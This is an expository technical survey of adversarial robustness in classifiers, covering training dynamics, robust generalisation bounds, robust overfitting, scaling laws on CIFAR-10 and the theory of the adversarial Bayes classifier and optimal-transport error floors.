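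*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies models that depend on the input only through a weighted sum and are trained by stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step. The inputs come from one or two Gaussian distributions, and the attacker can move each input only a limited l2 distance. As the number of input values grows, the randomness averages out, and the adversarial risk follows a fixed curve that can be computed in advance from a system of differential equations. The theorem covers the whole path of training and holds for learning rates that are not small.

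The clearest consequences concern the squared loss. If the model's error on an unaltered input is $r$, the attacker can increase its size by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so the adversarial loss is

$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_2+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The last term is the penalty of ridge regression, a standard method that adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. The middle term grows with both the error and the weights. Sabelli proves that for inputs from a single cloud, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, as if one were training on unaltered inputs with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that change during training. Both depend on the ratio of the size of the weights to the typical error. If this ratio settles, training ends at the solution of an ordinary ridge regression that uses the penalty's final value.

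Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of the adversarial risk. Ordinary least squares with noiseless targets does have such a rate, because a perfect model has zero error on every example and the gradients vanish at the solution. With an adversary, each example still has a loss of $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$ even when $r$ is zero, and the individual gradients keep moving the parameters.

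Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed the randomness and looked at gradient descent on a whole training set at once. Their model is the linear classifier with the logistic loss and an l-infinity budget $c$, so the objective contains $c\|w\|_1$ inside the loss. They assume that some linear classifier, with no constant term, gets every point of every ball right. In that case the weights grow without limit, and the theorem identifies the direction they end up in. For any constant learning rate, $w_t/\|w_t\|_2$ approaches the direction that maximises the smallest worst-case margin:

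$$u=\arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-c\|w\|_1\big)$$

Earlier proofs needed learning rates that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of input values, far below anything people use.

A training set of two points from their paper shows how adversarial training differs from ordinary training. The points are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, and the attacker's budget is 0.25. Ordinary training tends towards the direction (0.894, 0.447), which has the largest margin on the unaltered points. Adversarial training tends towards (1, 0), which ignores the second input value, because the attacker can cancel any benefit that value gives at the first point. The change in direction raises the first point's l-infinity robustness radius from 0.417 to 0.5 and leaves the second point's at 0.5.

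Training approaches this direction extremely slowly. After $t$ steps the distance from it shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and Feng and Paudice use these two points to prove that the rate cannot be better in general. The ratio is about 0.28 after a thousand steps and still 0.19 after a million. Real training stops long before the limit, so the limiting direction may be a poor guide to the classifier that training produces.

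In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large learning rate may make the loss jump around at first, but eventually the loss only falls, and a well-chosen large rate speeds up training overall. Feng and Paudice's second theorem shows that adversarial training does not guarantee this. For any budget $c$ between 0 and 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, they construct a training set on which the loss after $T$ steps is still above a constant that depends only on $c$, whatever the learning rate. If training continues forever, the loss goes up infinitely many times.

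The construction uses a single example with one large input value, equal to 2, and a huge number of tiny ones, each smaller than the budget. The tiny values are non-robust features in Balcan's sense, and their weights flip sign in much the same way. The $c\|w\|_1$ term pushes a positive weight down past zero, then pushes it back up. Each swing is small, but there are so many that their total outweighs the progress on the large value. A smaller learning rate shrinks both the swings and the progress. For $T=100$ the example needs about 1.6 billion input values, so real data shouldn't be expected to be this bad. On any one training set that meets the assumption, the loss still eventually falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

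Feng and Paudice also trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. In ordinary training, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays near there. In adversarial training, it also climbed at first but then oscillated and drifted downwards. This happened with four types of network, including a ResNet and a vision transformer, and with both l-infinity and l2 attacks. Small random changes to the images did not have this effect, so it isn't just a result of the inputs changing at every step.

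They measured the sharpness with the attacked images held fixed, which leaves out how the worst input moves when the parameters change. They also trained on the full dataset at every step with the squared loss, whereas most adversarial training uses small batches and cross-entropy. In a two-parameter model that they could analyse completely, the final sharpness was close to $2/\eta$ without an attacker, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With an attacker whose budget is $c$, it was at most of the order of $\eta+c^2$, which is close to zero for the small learning rates and budgets people normally use.

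## From training data to new data

Training lowers the average adversarial loss on a finite set of examples, whereas adversarial risk is an average over the whole data distribution. With $n$ training examples, the training loop can only work on the sample version:

$$\hat R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(f,x',y_i)$$

The *robust generalisation gap* is $R_{\text{adv}}(f)-\hat R_{\text{adv}}(f)$. Under the 0-1 loss, it is the robust accuracy on the training examples minus the robust accuracy on new ones.

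This gap can be large. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against PGD until it classified almost all the training images correctly under attack. On test images its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower. It labelled about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so its gap on unaltered images was at most 13 points. On MNIST the robust gap was small.

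### What the maximum adds

If someone picks a classifier before seeing the sample, the gap between its average loss on the sample and its expected loss on new data is only sampling noise. Training picks a classifier because it does well on the sample, so part of its success there is luck. The possible amount of luck depends on how many different patterns of losses the available classifiers can produce on the training examples.

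Taking the maximum loss over each ball can increase the number of loss patterns that a set of classifiers produces on the training data. Suppose many classifiers label all four images in a tiny training set correctly, so their ordinary 0-1 losses are identical. One classifier may still make an error within the ball around the first image, and another within the balls around the second and fourth, so their adversarial losses can form up to 16 patterns. Training can reach the pattern with no errors by bending the decision boundary around those four balls, but this may not reduce errors in the balls around new images.

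Rademacher complexity puts a number on this. For each training example, toss a fair coin and record $\sigma_i=+1$ or $-1$. The complexity of a set of functions $\mathcal H$ is how well its best member can match the tosses, on average:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

A set of classifiers that can match coin tosses can also fit noise in the data. For a linear classifier under an l-infinity attack, the worst margin is $y\,(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the attack adds $-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\sum_i\sigma_i$ to the sum of the margins weighted by the tosses $\sigma_i$. When the tosses come up −1 more often than +1, this term is larger for classifiers with a large $\|w\|_1$. The imbalance is typically about $\sqrt n$, so after division by $n$ the gain is of order $\varepsilon\|w\|_1/\sqrt n$.

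### A bound for linear classifiers

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, turned this into a guarantee. Take linear classifiers without a constant term on inputs with $d$ values, and suppose their weights satisfy $\|w\|_p\le W$ for some $p\ge1$. Let $q$ be the number with $1/p+1/q=1$. Suppose also that the loss depends only on the margin, lies between 0 and 1, never rises as the margin rises, and has a slope of at most $\kappa$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ independent training examples, every classifier in the set satisfies

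$$R_{\text{adv}}(w)\ \le\ \hat R_{\text{adv}}(w)+2\kappa\Big(C_n+\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad C_n=\frac Wn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i x_i\Big\|_q$$

The bound holds for all the classifiers at once, including the one chosen in training. When ε = 0, it becomes a standard bound for ordinary risk. The attack's term is proportional to ε, and it includes the factor $d^{1/q}$ because $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $Wd^{1/q}$. This factor is $\sqrt d$ if the limit is on the l2 norm of the weights, but 1 if the limit is on the l1 norm, in which case the term does not depend on the dimension. Yin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound on the complexity, so a tighter analysis of the same quantity could improve the extra term only by a constant factor.

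Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, derived much the same bound but reached the opposite conclusion, that attacks have a fairly limited effect on generalisation. The two results are compatible because Khim and Loh limit the dual norm of the weights directly. For an l-infinity attack this means limiting $\|w\|_1$, so $d$ does not appear in their bound. For an l2 attack the dual norm is the l2 norm, so an ordinary limit on the l2 norm of the weights is enough to keep $d$ out of the bound. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* works out when the dimension matters for attacks in any $\ell_p$ norm.

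CIFAR-10's numbers favour Khim and Loh's reading, at least for linear classifiers. With a limit on the l2 norm, the attack's term is $1.74\,W/\sqrt n$ at the usual budget. The ordinary term $C_n$ is roughly $W/\sqrt n$ times the l2 norm of a typical image. That norm is about 28 if pixel values are around 0.5. The attack therefore adds less than a tenth to the complexity, far too little to explain a gap of 50 points.

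The theory is looser for neural networks. Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity of a standard set of networks contains a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas a known bound for ordinary training depends only logarithmically on the dimension $d$. Khim and Loh get an upper bound by letting the attacker choose a different perturbation for every path through the network. Like interval bound propagation, this gives a loose bound because it allows combinations of neuron values that no single input can produce.

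### Two Gaussian clouds

A uniform bound gives only an upper limit on the gap. Schmidt and colleagues looked for a problem where robust learning provably needs more data, whatever the method. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of its $d$ values, where θ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$. The standard deviation σ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions the noise is much larger than the signal in any single value, but the signal adds up over all of them.

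One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sees a pair $(x,y)$ and uses $w=yx$ as its weights. On a new input, the signal contributes about $d$ to the margin. The noise in the weights and the noise in the new input are independent, so their product contributes about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, a small fraction of $d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error is at most 1% with high probability.

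An l-infinity attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Each weight contains noise of size $\sigma$, so $\|w\|_1$ is of order $\sigma d$, and the attack eliminates the margin once $\varepsilon\sigma$ is around 1. Averaging $yx$ over $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. The theorem confirms this for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4.

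Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 5 and ε is 0.25. A classifier learned from one example has an average margin of about 10,000 with a spread of about 2,600, so it is almost never wrong on unaltered inputs. The attack lowers every margin by about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time. With four examples, the attack lowers the margin by only 5,400, and the adversarial error is below 0.1%. The number of examples needed grows with $\sqrt d$. If $d$ is a hundred million and σ is 50, one example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, but it takes about 400 to keep the same share of the margin under attack as four did before.

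No other learning method can do much better. If θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and $n\le c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ for a certain constant $c$, the expected adversarial error of any method is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is close to random guessing when $d$ is large. The proof uses an attack built from the sample alone. After a few examples, the best estimate of θ has entries close to zero. If they are all smaller than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given only the sample, both classes then have the same distribution, so no rule learned from it can separate them. Someone who knew θ could still classify robustly, so the obstacle here is a shortage of data.

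Much of that data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that in this model a single labelled example suffices if there are enough unlabelled ones. The unlabelled inputs form two clusters, around θ and −θ, and the labelled example shows which class each cluster belongs to.

The number of extra examples that robust learning needs also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is exactly 1 or −1, and a classifier can undo any attack with ε below 1 by rounding each value back, so one example is enough for robust learning too. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a layer that rounds their pixels greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

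### When adversarial training backfires

With very little data, adversarial training can do worse than ordinary training against the attack it trains on. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, prove this for linear classifiers with fewer examples than dimensions. The first input value is $yr/2$, which always reveals the label, and the others are noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can change only the first value, by less than $r/2$. They call this attack *directed* because it changes only the information that identifies the class.

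When examples are few, the noise alone separates them by some margin γ. A classifier that maximises the worst-case margin gives the first value a weight proportional to $r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ and the noise a weight proportional to γ. A larger training budget therefore makes the classifier rely less on the one value that is always informative. Its adversarial error at a test budget $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ works out as

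$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The error rises with the training budget. With $r=12$, σ = 1, and 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, γ is about 4.4. At a test budget of 4.5, the adversarial error is about 2% after ordinary training and 30% after adversarial training with the same budget.

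Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in networks that distinguished water birds from land birds, when the attack darkened, brightened or blurred the bird itself. Against motion blur, adversarial training hurt with 20 training images and helped with 50. The theorem also covers small l1 balls, where the best attack puts its whole budget into the first value. For l2 and l-infinity balls, adversarial training helped in their experiments even with few images, so the result is a reason for caution with attacks that target the object, such as occlusion and bad lighting.

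### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also do worse on new data if it runs for too long. In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can because test performance rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the error under a 10-step PGD attack. They cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. Just after the first cut, the adversarial error on test images fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on the training images kept falling.

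The pattern appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Ball | Lowest adversarial error during training | Adversarial error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | l-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

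Stopping training early recovers most of the lost robustness. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point, because choosing it by test error would leak information from the test set. A smaller network stopped this way had an adversarial error of 46.9%, against 46.7% at its best point on the test set. The finding also undercut claims of progress over plain PGD training, which reached 42.3% with early stopping, compared with the 43.4% TRADES had reported on the same architecture under the same attack. TRADES had appeared clearly better than plain PGD training because its figure came from a network stopped early.

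Weight penalties, masking patches of the training images and blending pairs of images are other standard remedies for overfitting, but all left a higher error at the end of training than early stopping did. The only improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, which reduced the error to 40.2%.

Researchers still dispute the cause. A lack of data is an obvious possibility, given Schmidt's theorem and the benefit of extra photographs, but it does not explain why the decline begins when the learning rate drops. Excess network size is a poor explanation, because wider networks had lower adversarial error at their best point and at the end of training. Smoother learning-rate schedules only smoothed the curves, and their best results were worse.

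Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, offer an account that does fit the timing. They treat the parameters during training as a random cloud, kept in motion by the noise in small batches. Their bound on the adversarial loss on new data contains the term

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i s_i^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the training loss in direction $i$ and $s_i$ is the spread of the cloud in that direction. A tenfold cut in the learning rate shrinks the cloud almost at once, which lowers this term and matches the dip in test error. But a high learning rate also keeps training out of sharply curved regions, where its steps would overshoot. With their settings, the limit on the curvature rises from 38 to 380 after the first cut and to 3,800 after the second. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvatures roughly quadrupled between passes 100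 and 150 and the gradient noise doubled, so the term grew again as the test error rose.

Penalising curvature during training slowed this growth and narrowed the gap, which supports the account. It also left a higher training loss, so too strong a penalty may prevent the network from fitting the data. The evidence is still mostly a match between curves, based on a quadratic approximation and the 20 largest curvatures. Feng and Paudice saw curvature drift downwards in adversarial training, but they used the full dataset at every step and a different loss, so the two findings need not conflict. Rival theories start from the influence of individual training images, or from how much a trained network changes when one training example changes. Xu and Zhang argue that such theories describe a network at a fixed point in training and so don't capture the change over time.

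### More data, real and synthetic

Most of the large gains in robust accuracy since 2018 have come with more training images, usually combined with larger networks. These are CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 from RobustBench, using the best-known figure for each network:

| Year | Network | Images added to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
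| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-34-20, stopped early | None | 53.42% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

Two entries from one 2020 paper nearly isolate the effect of data. A WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% with CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with extra photographs. The synthetic images come from generative models trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so they add no new photographs, but they still help. The improvement from 66.10% to 70.69% used half as many synthetic images, from a better generator.

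Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the mixture of real and synthetic images used to train a vision transformer, an architecture that usually needs a lot of data. Trained only on CIFAR-10 images, it classified 77.2% of unaltered images correctly and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%, and training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well.

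A larger transformer, trained for five times the usual 2,000 passes, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. Wu and colleagues used the network from the end of training, without early stopping, which suggests that robust overfitting is a much smaller problem when synthetic images are plentiful. Their AutoAttack result is higher than the top RobustBench entry of 73.71%, though RobustBench did not yet list it in April 2026.

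### Scaling laws and a plateau near 90%

The 73.71% network came out of an attempt to predict how far this approach can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They used seven generator settings of differing quality and, with rare exceptions, showed each image to a network only once. They then fitted formulas to the test loss, which combined ordinary and adversarial loss. For images of perfect quality, the main formula is

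$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. More parameters shrink the first term and more images the second, but neither affects $E$, the loss that remains at unlimited scale. With imperfect images, $B$ and $E$ also depend on image quality.

The formulas were useful at scales close to those of the experiments. They implied that the previous leader, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of computing used to train it and had been trained on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59%.

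At unlimited scale, the fitted loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Approaching that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The best network used a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation across almost nine powers of ten is fragile, and the 90% figure also relies on converting loss to accuracy well outside the measured range. The experiments covered only one family of networks and one training recipe. Wu and colleagues' transformer shows that a different architecture can shift the curve, though it is still 15 points below the plateau.

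### What people see in the altered images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the plateau came from a flaw in their formulas or from the task itself. They took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network and asked three people to label the altered versions, then the originals. The people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, around 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted plateau.

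The close agreement could be partly luck. All three people belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. People also misread roughly a tenth of the original images, so they would have made about three points' worth of the missing 9.5 points of errors without any attack. The 90.46% figure is also not human robust accuracy as defined, because the attack searched for images that fool the network. Searching each ball for the images hardest for people could only lower the figure.

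More importantly, changes within the usual ball, of radius 8/255, can alter what a CIFAR-10 image shows, even though people seldom notice changes of that size on ordinary photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of four raters, the three people and GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the images seem to have come to look like a different object. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

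A classifier that agrees with people about such an image still counts as wrong. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network still trails people by 17 points, so invalid images explain only a small part of its errors. The 7% is specific to this network and this attack. The attack stopped at the first image that fooled the network, so it may have missed invalid images in the balls around the other test images.

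## The lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach

More data and larger networks have lowered adversarial error, but for some data distributions, no classifier can bring it below a certain positive value. To find that value, suppose we know the distribution exactly and can use any classifier, including ones that no network could represent.

Most of what follows uses one example with two equally common labels. Inputs labelled −1 are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and inputs labelled +1 are spread evenly from 1 to 2. A threshold at 1 separates them, so its ordinary error is 0. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.1 can push the −1 inputs above 0.9 and the +1 inputs below 1.1 across the threshold. These inputs make up a tenth of each class, so the adversarial error is 0.1. No other classifier does better, as a calculation below confirms.

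### The adversarial Bayes classifier

Without an attacker, the classifier with the lowest error is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label. An *adversarial Bayes classifier* is any classifier that minimises the adversarial error instead.

The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is much harder to find than the one with the lowest standard risk. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, point out that we can't choose its answers one input at a time. The adversarial loss at an input depends on the answers throughout the epsilon ball around it, and each answer can affect the loss at many other inputs.

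A sequence of classifiers might approach the lowest possible adversarial risk without any classifier reaching it, so the existence of a best classifier needs proof. For two labels and closed balls in any norm, Awasthi and colleagues prove that one exists if at least one class has a density, meaning its probability is spread over a volume and not concentrated on isolated points or thin surfaces. The first version of their paper omitted this condition. A later theorem, restated in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, doesn't require it. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) treats more than two labels.

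There is always a best classifier whose +1 region has no thin slivers, meaning that every point in the region belongs to some ball of radius ε that lies wholly inside it. The attacker can push any +1 input out of a sliver and can push nearby −1 inputs into it, so removing the sliver never increases the adversarial risk.

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, works out the one-dimensional case in detail. Let $\rho_-$ and $\rho_+$ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by how common the class is, and suppose the classifier answers +1 to the right of a boundary $a$. Moving $a$ slightly to the right exposes more +1 inputs near $a+\varepsilon$ and protects more −1 inputs near $a-\varepsilon$. If the densities are continuous there, the two effects must balance at the best position:

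$$\rho_+(a+\varepsilon)=\rho_-(a-\varepsilon)$$

With ε = 0 this is the usual condition that both labels are equally probable at the boundary.

In one of Frank's examples, inputs lie between −1 and 1. The rarer label has weighted density $(1+x)/6$ and the more common one has $(1-x)/3$. The best ordinary threshold is 1/3, with an error of 0.222. At a budget of 0.2, the best threshold moves to 0.4 and the adversarial error is 0.32. Above a budget of about 0.225, no threshold does better than giving every input the more common label, which is wrong a third of the time.

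### When the best classifier is unique

In the opening example, every threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 is equally good. With a threshold at $t$, an adversary can cause a share $1.1-t$ of the −1 inputs and $t-0.9$ of the +1 inputs to be misclassified, and these shares always add up to 0.2.

Other ties are harmless. Suppose all the −1 inputs lie between −0.25 and 0.25, all the +1 inputs lie outside that range, and +1 is so much more common that always answering +1 is best at a budget of 0.15. Changing the answer to −1 anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 doesn't change the adversarial error, because the attacker can't move any +1 input into that interval and can push every −1 input out of it.

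Frank defines uniqueness so that ties of this second kind don't count. Take two adversarial Bayes classifiers and keep their answers wherever they agree. If every way of filling in the remaining answers still gives the lowest adversarial error, the two are *equivalent up to degeneracy*. Frank calls the best classifier *unique up to degeneracy* when this holds for every such pair.

The classifiers with thresholds at 0.9 and 1.1 fail the test. Their labels differ only between 0.9 and 1.1, so we may choose either label at each point there, for example +1 from 0.9 to 1 and −1 from 1 to 1.1. The attacker can fool this mixed classifier on every −1 input above 0.8 and every +1 input below 1.2, which gives an adversarial error of 0.2.

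When the data have a density, a simpler test is whether all the best classifiers misclassify the same share of −1 inputs under attack. The best classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when they do. Here the threshold at 0.9 misclassifies a fifth of the −1 inputs under attack, and the threshold at 1.1 misclassifies none.

Whether the optimal classifier is unique can depend on the budget ε. For two equally common Gaussian classes on a line with the same variance, it is unique exactly when ε is less than half the distance between their means. At larger budgets, always answering −1 and always answering +1 are both optimal, and each is wrong half the time.

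### An attacker who moves the distribution

So far the attacker has picked a point in each ball. We can also describe an attack by its result, which is a new distribution of inputs for each class. To limit such an attacker, we need a distance between distributions.

A *coupling* of two distributions $p$ and $p'$ is a plan for turning one into the other. It says how much probability moves from each place to each other place, and it may split the probability at one point among several destinations. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is the longest move in the best plan:

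$$W_\infty(p,p')=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\ \|x-x'\|$$

where π ranges over all couplings and "ess sup" means the largest value apart from cases of probability zero. The distance is at most ε exactly when some plan moves nothing further than ε. If $A$ is the region where the classifier answers +1, and $p_-$ and $p_+$ are the input distributions of two equally common classes, the adversarial error becomes

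$$\max_{\substack{W_\infty(p_-,p'_-)\le\varepsilon\\ W_\infty(p_+,p'_+)\le\varepsilon}}\ \tfrac12\,p'_-(A)+\tfrac12\,p'_+(A^c)$$

where $A^c$ is the rest of the input space.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* compares this version with three others:

| Definition | What the attacker chooses |
|---|---|
| Set expansion | The worst point in each ball, as in the usual formula |
| Transport map | One rule that sends each input to a fixed point in its ball |
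| Markov kernel | A random move within the ball for each input |
| Coupling | A new distribution for each class, within $W_\infty$ distance ε |

An attacker facing a fixed classifier gains nothing by moving inputs at random, because always making the most damaging move does at least as well. The definitions can therefore differ only for technical reasons, such as when picking the worst point in each ball gives a rule whose average loss is not well defined.

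With two labels and the 0-1 loss, the set-expansion, map and coupling definitions agree whenever $A$ is a Borel set. Borel sets include any region built from boxes by countably many unions and complements. For other losses, all four definitions agree if the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, as every continuous loss is. Upper semicontinuity means that the loss at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby.

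### Why the worst case may have no probability

To average the worst-case loss, we need the probability of the set of inputs on which the attacker succeeds. Not every set has a probability, and taking a maximum over a ball can turn a set that has one into a set that doesn't.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a simple example with an unusual attacker. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, and the label changes at 1. The attacker can add exactly 1 to inputs in some set $M$ of numbers between 0 and 1, but cannot change any others. The attack changes the classifier's answer exactly on $M$, so its success rate is undefined if $M$ is too irregular to have a length.

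With ordinary epsilon balls, the irregularity has to come from the classifier. Set expansion turns $A$ into the union of the balls around its points. There can be uncountably many balls, and the rules of probability guarantee only that countable unions of measurable sets are measurable.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* builds a counterexample from a known Borel set in a flat square whose projection onto one side of the square is not a Borel set. The paper bends the square into half a cylinder of radius ε around a straight line and calls the bent set $A$. Each point on the line is at distance ε from the slice of the half-cylinder directly around it and further from every other slice. The attacker can therefore reach $A$ from that point exactly when $A$ has a point in that slice. The starting points from which the attacker succeeds form the original projection, which is not a Borel set.

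This problem disappears if the balls are open, because any union of open balls is open. If the balls are closed, we can extend the probabilities to a larger family of sets. Awasthi and colleagues use the *universally measurable* sets, because expanding one of these sets gives another. When the inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, the Lebesgue measurable sets also work, since the open and closed expansions of a region differ only by a set of zero volume.

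A third fix is to count every point whose distance from $A$ is at most ε, but this can include points from which an attacker can't reach $A$ by moving at most ε. If $A$ is the open interval from 0 to 1, the point −ε is at distance ε from $A$, but an attacker there has to move further than ε to get inside. These extra points have probability zero when both classes have densities.

Measurability is not a problem for a trained network with a continuous score, because the inputs with a positive score form an open set, the others form a closed set, and the expansions of both are measurable. It did matter for the theory, and the original version of Awasthi and colleagues' paper contained a measurability error.

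### Limiting the average move

A $W_\infty$ budget limits the distance of each move separately, while many other methods in distributionally robust optimisation limit an average. For example, a method may let the attacker choose any distribution $p'$ for which some coupling has an average distance of at most ε. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi took this approach in 2017, with a Wasserstein budget based on an average transport cost.

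The average budget allows far more damage in the opening example. If the average move within each class can be up to 0.1, the attacker can move only the inputs near the threshold. Moving all the inputs within a distance $t$ of it requires an average move of $t^2/2$, which reaches 0.1 at $t=0.447$. The threshold at 1 then has an error of 0.447, compared with 0.1 when no input may move further than 0.1. An attacker with an average budget can always do at least as much damage as one with a $W_\infty$ budget of the same size, because limiting every move also limits the average.

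One can also make the attacker pay for distance. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study an attacker who maximises the classifier's loss minus the total cost of the moves. If a move costs nothing up to ε and an infinite amount beyond it, this is the usual epsilon ball. If the cost rises with the square of the distance, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \big[L(f,x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2\big]$$

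for each input, where γ is the price. For a smooth loss, a high enough price leaves only one peak, so following the gradient finds the true maximum. The drawback is that a penalty on distance doesn't guarantee anything about a fixed ball as directly as a hard limit does. An input may move a long way if the gain in loss is large enough.

### The floor as a transport cost

If two inputs with different labels are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, so every classifier fails on at least one. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses this to derive a lower bound on the error. The more of one class that can be paired with the other in this way, the higher the bound. When any classifier is allowed, the largest such pairing gives the exact minimum error.

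Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the cheapest such pairing. Here a pair costs 0 if its members are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise:

$$D_\varepsilon(p_-,p_+)=\inf_\pi\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\big]$$

For two equally likely classes, the lowest adversarial error is

$$\min_A\ \text{adversarial error}(A)=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_-,p_+)\big]$$

When ε = 0, $D_\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error.

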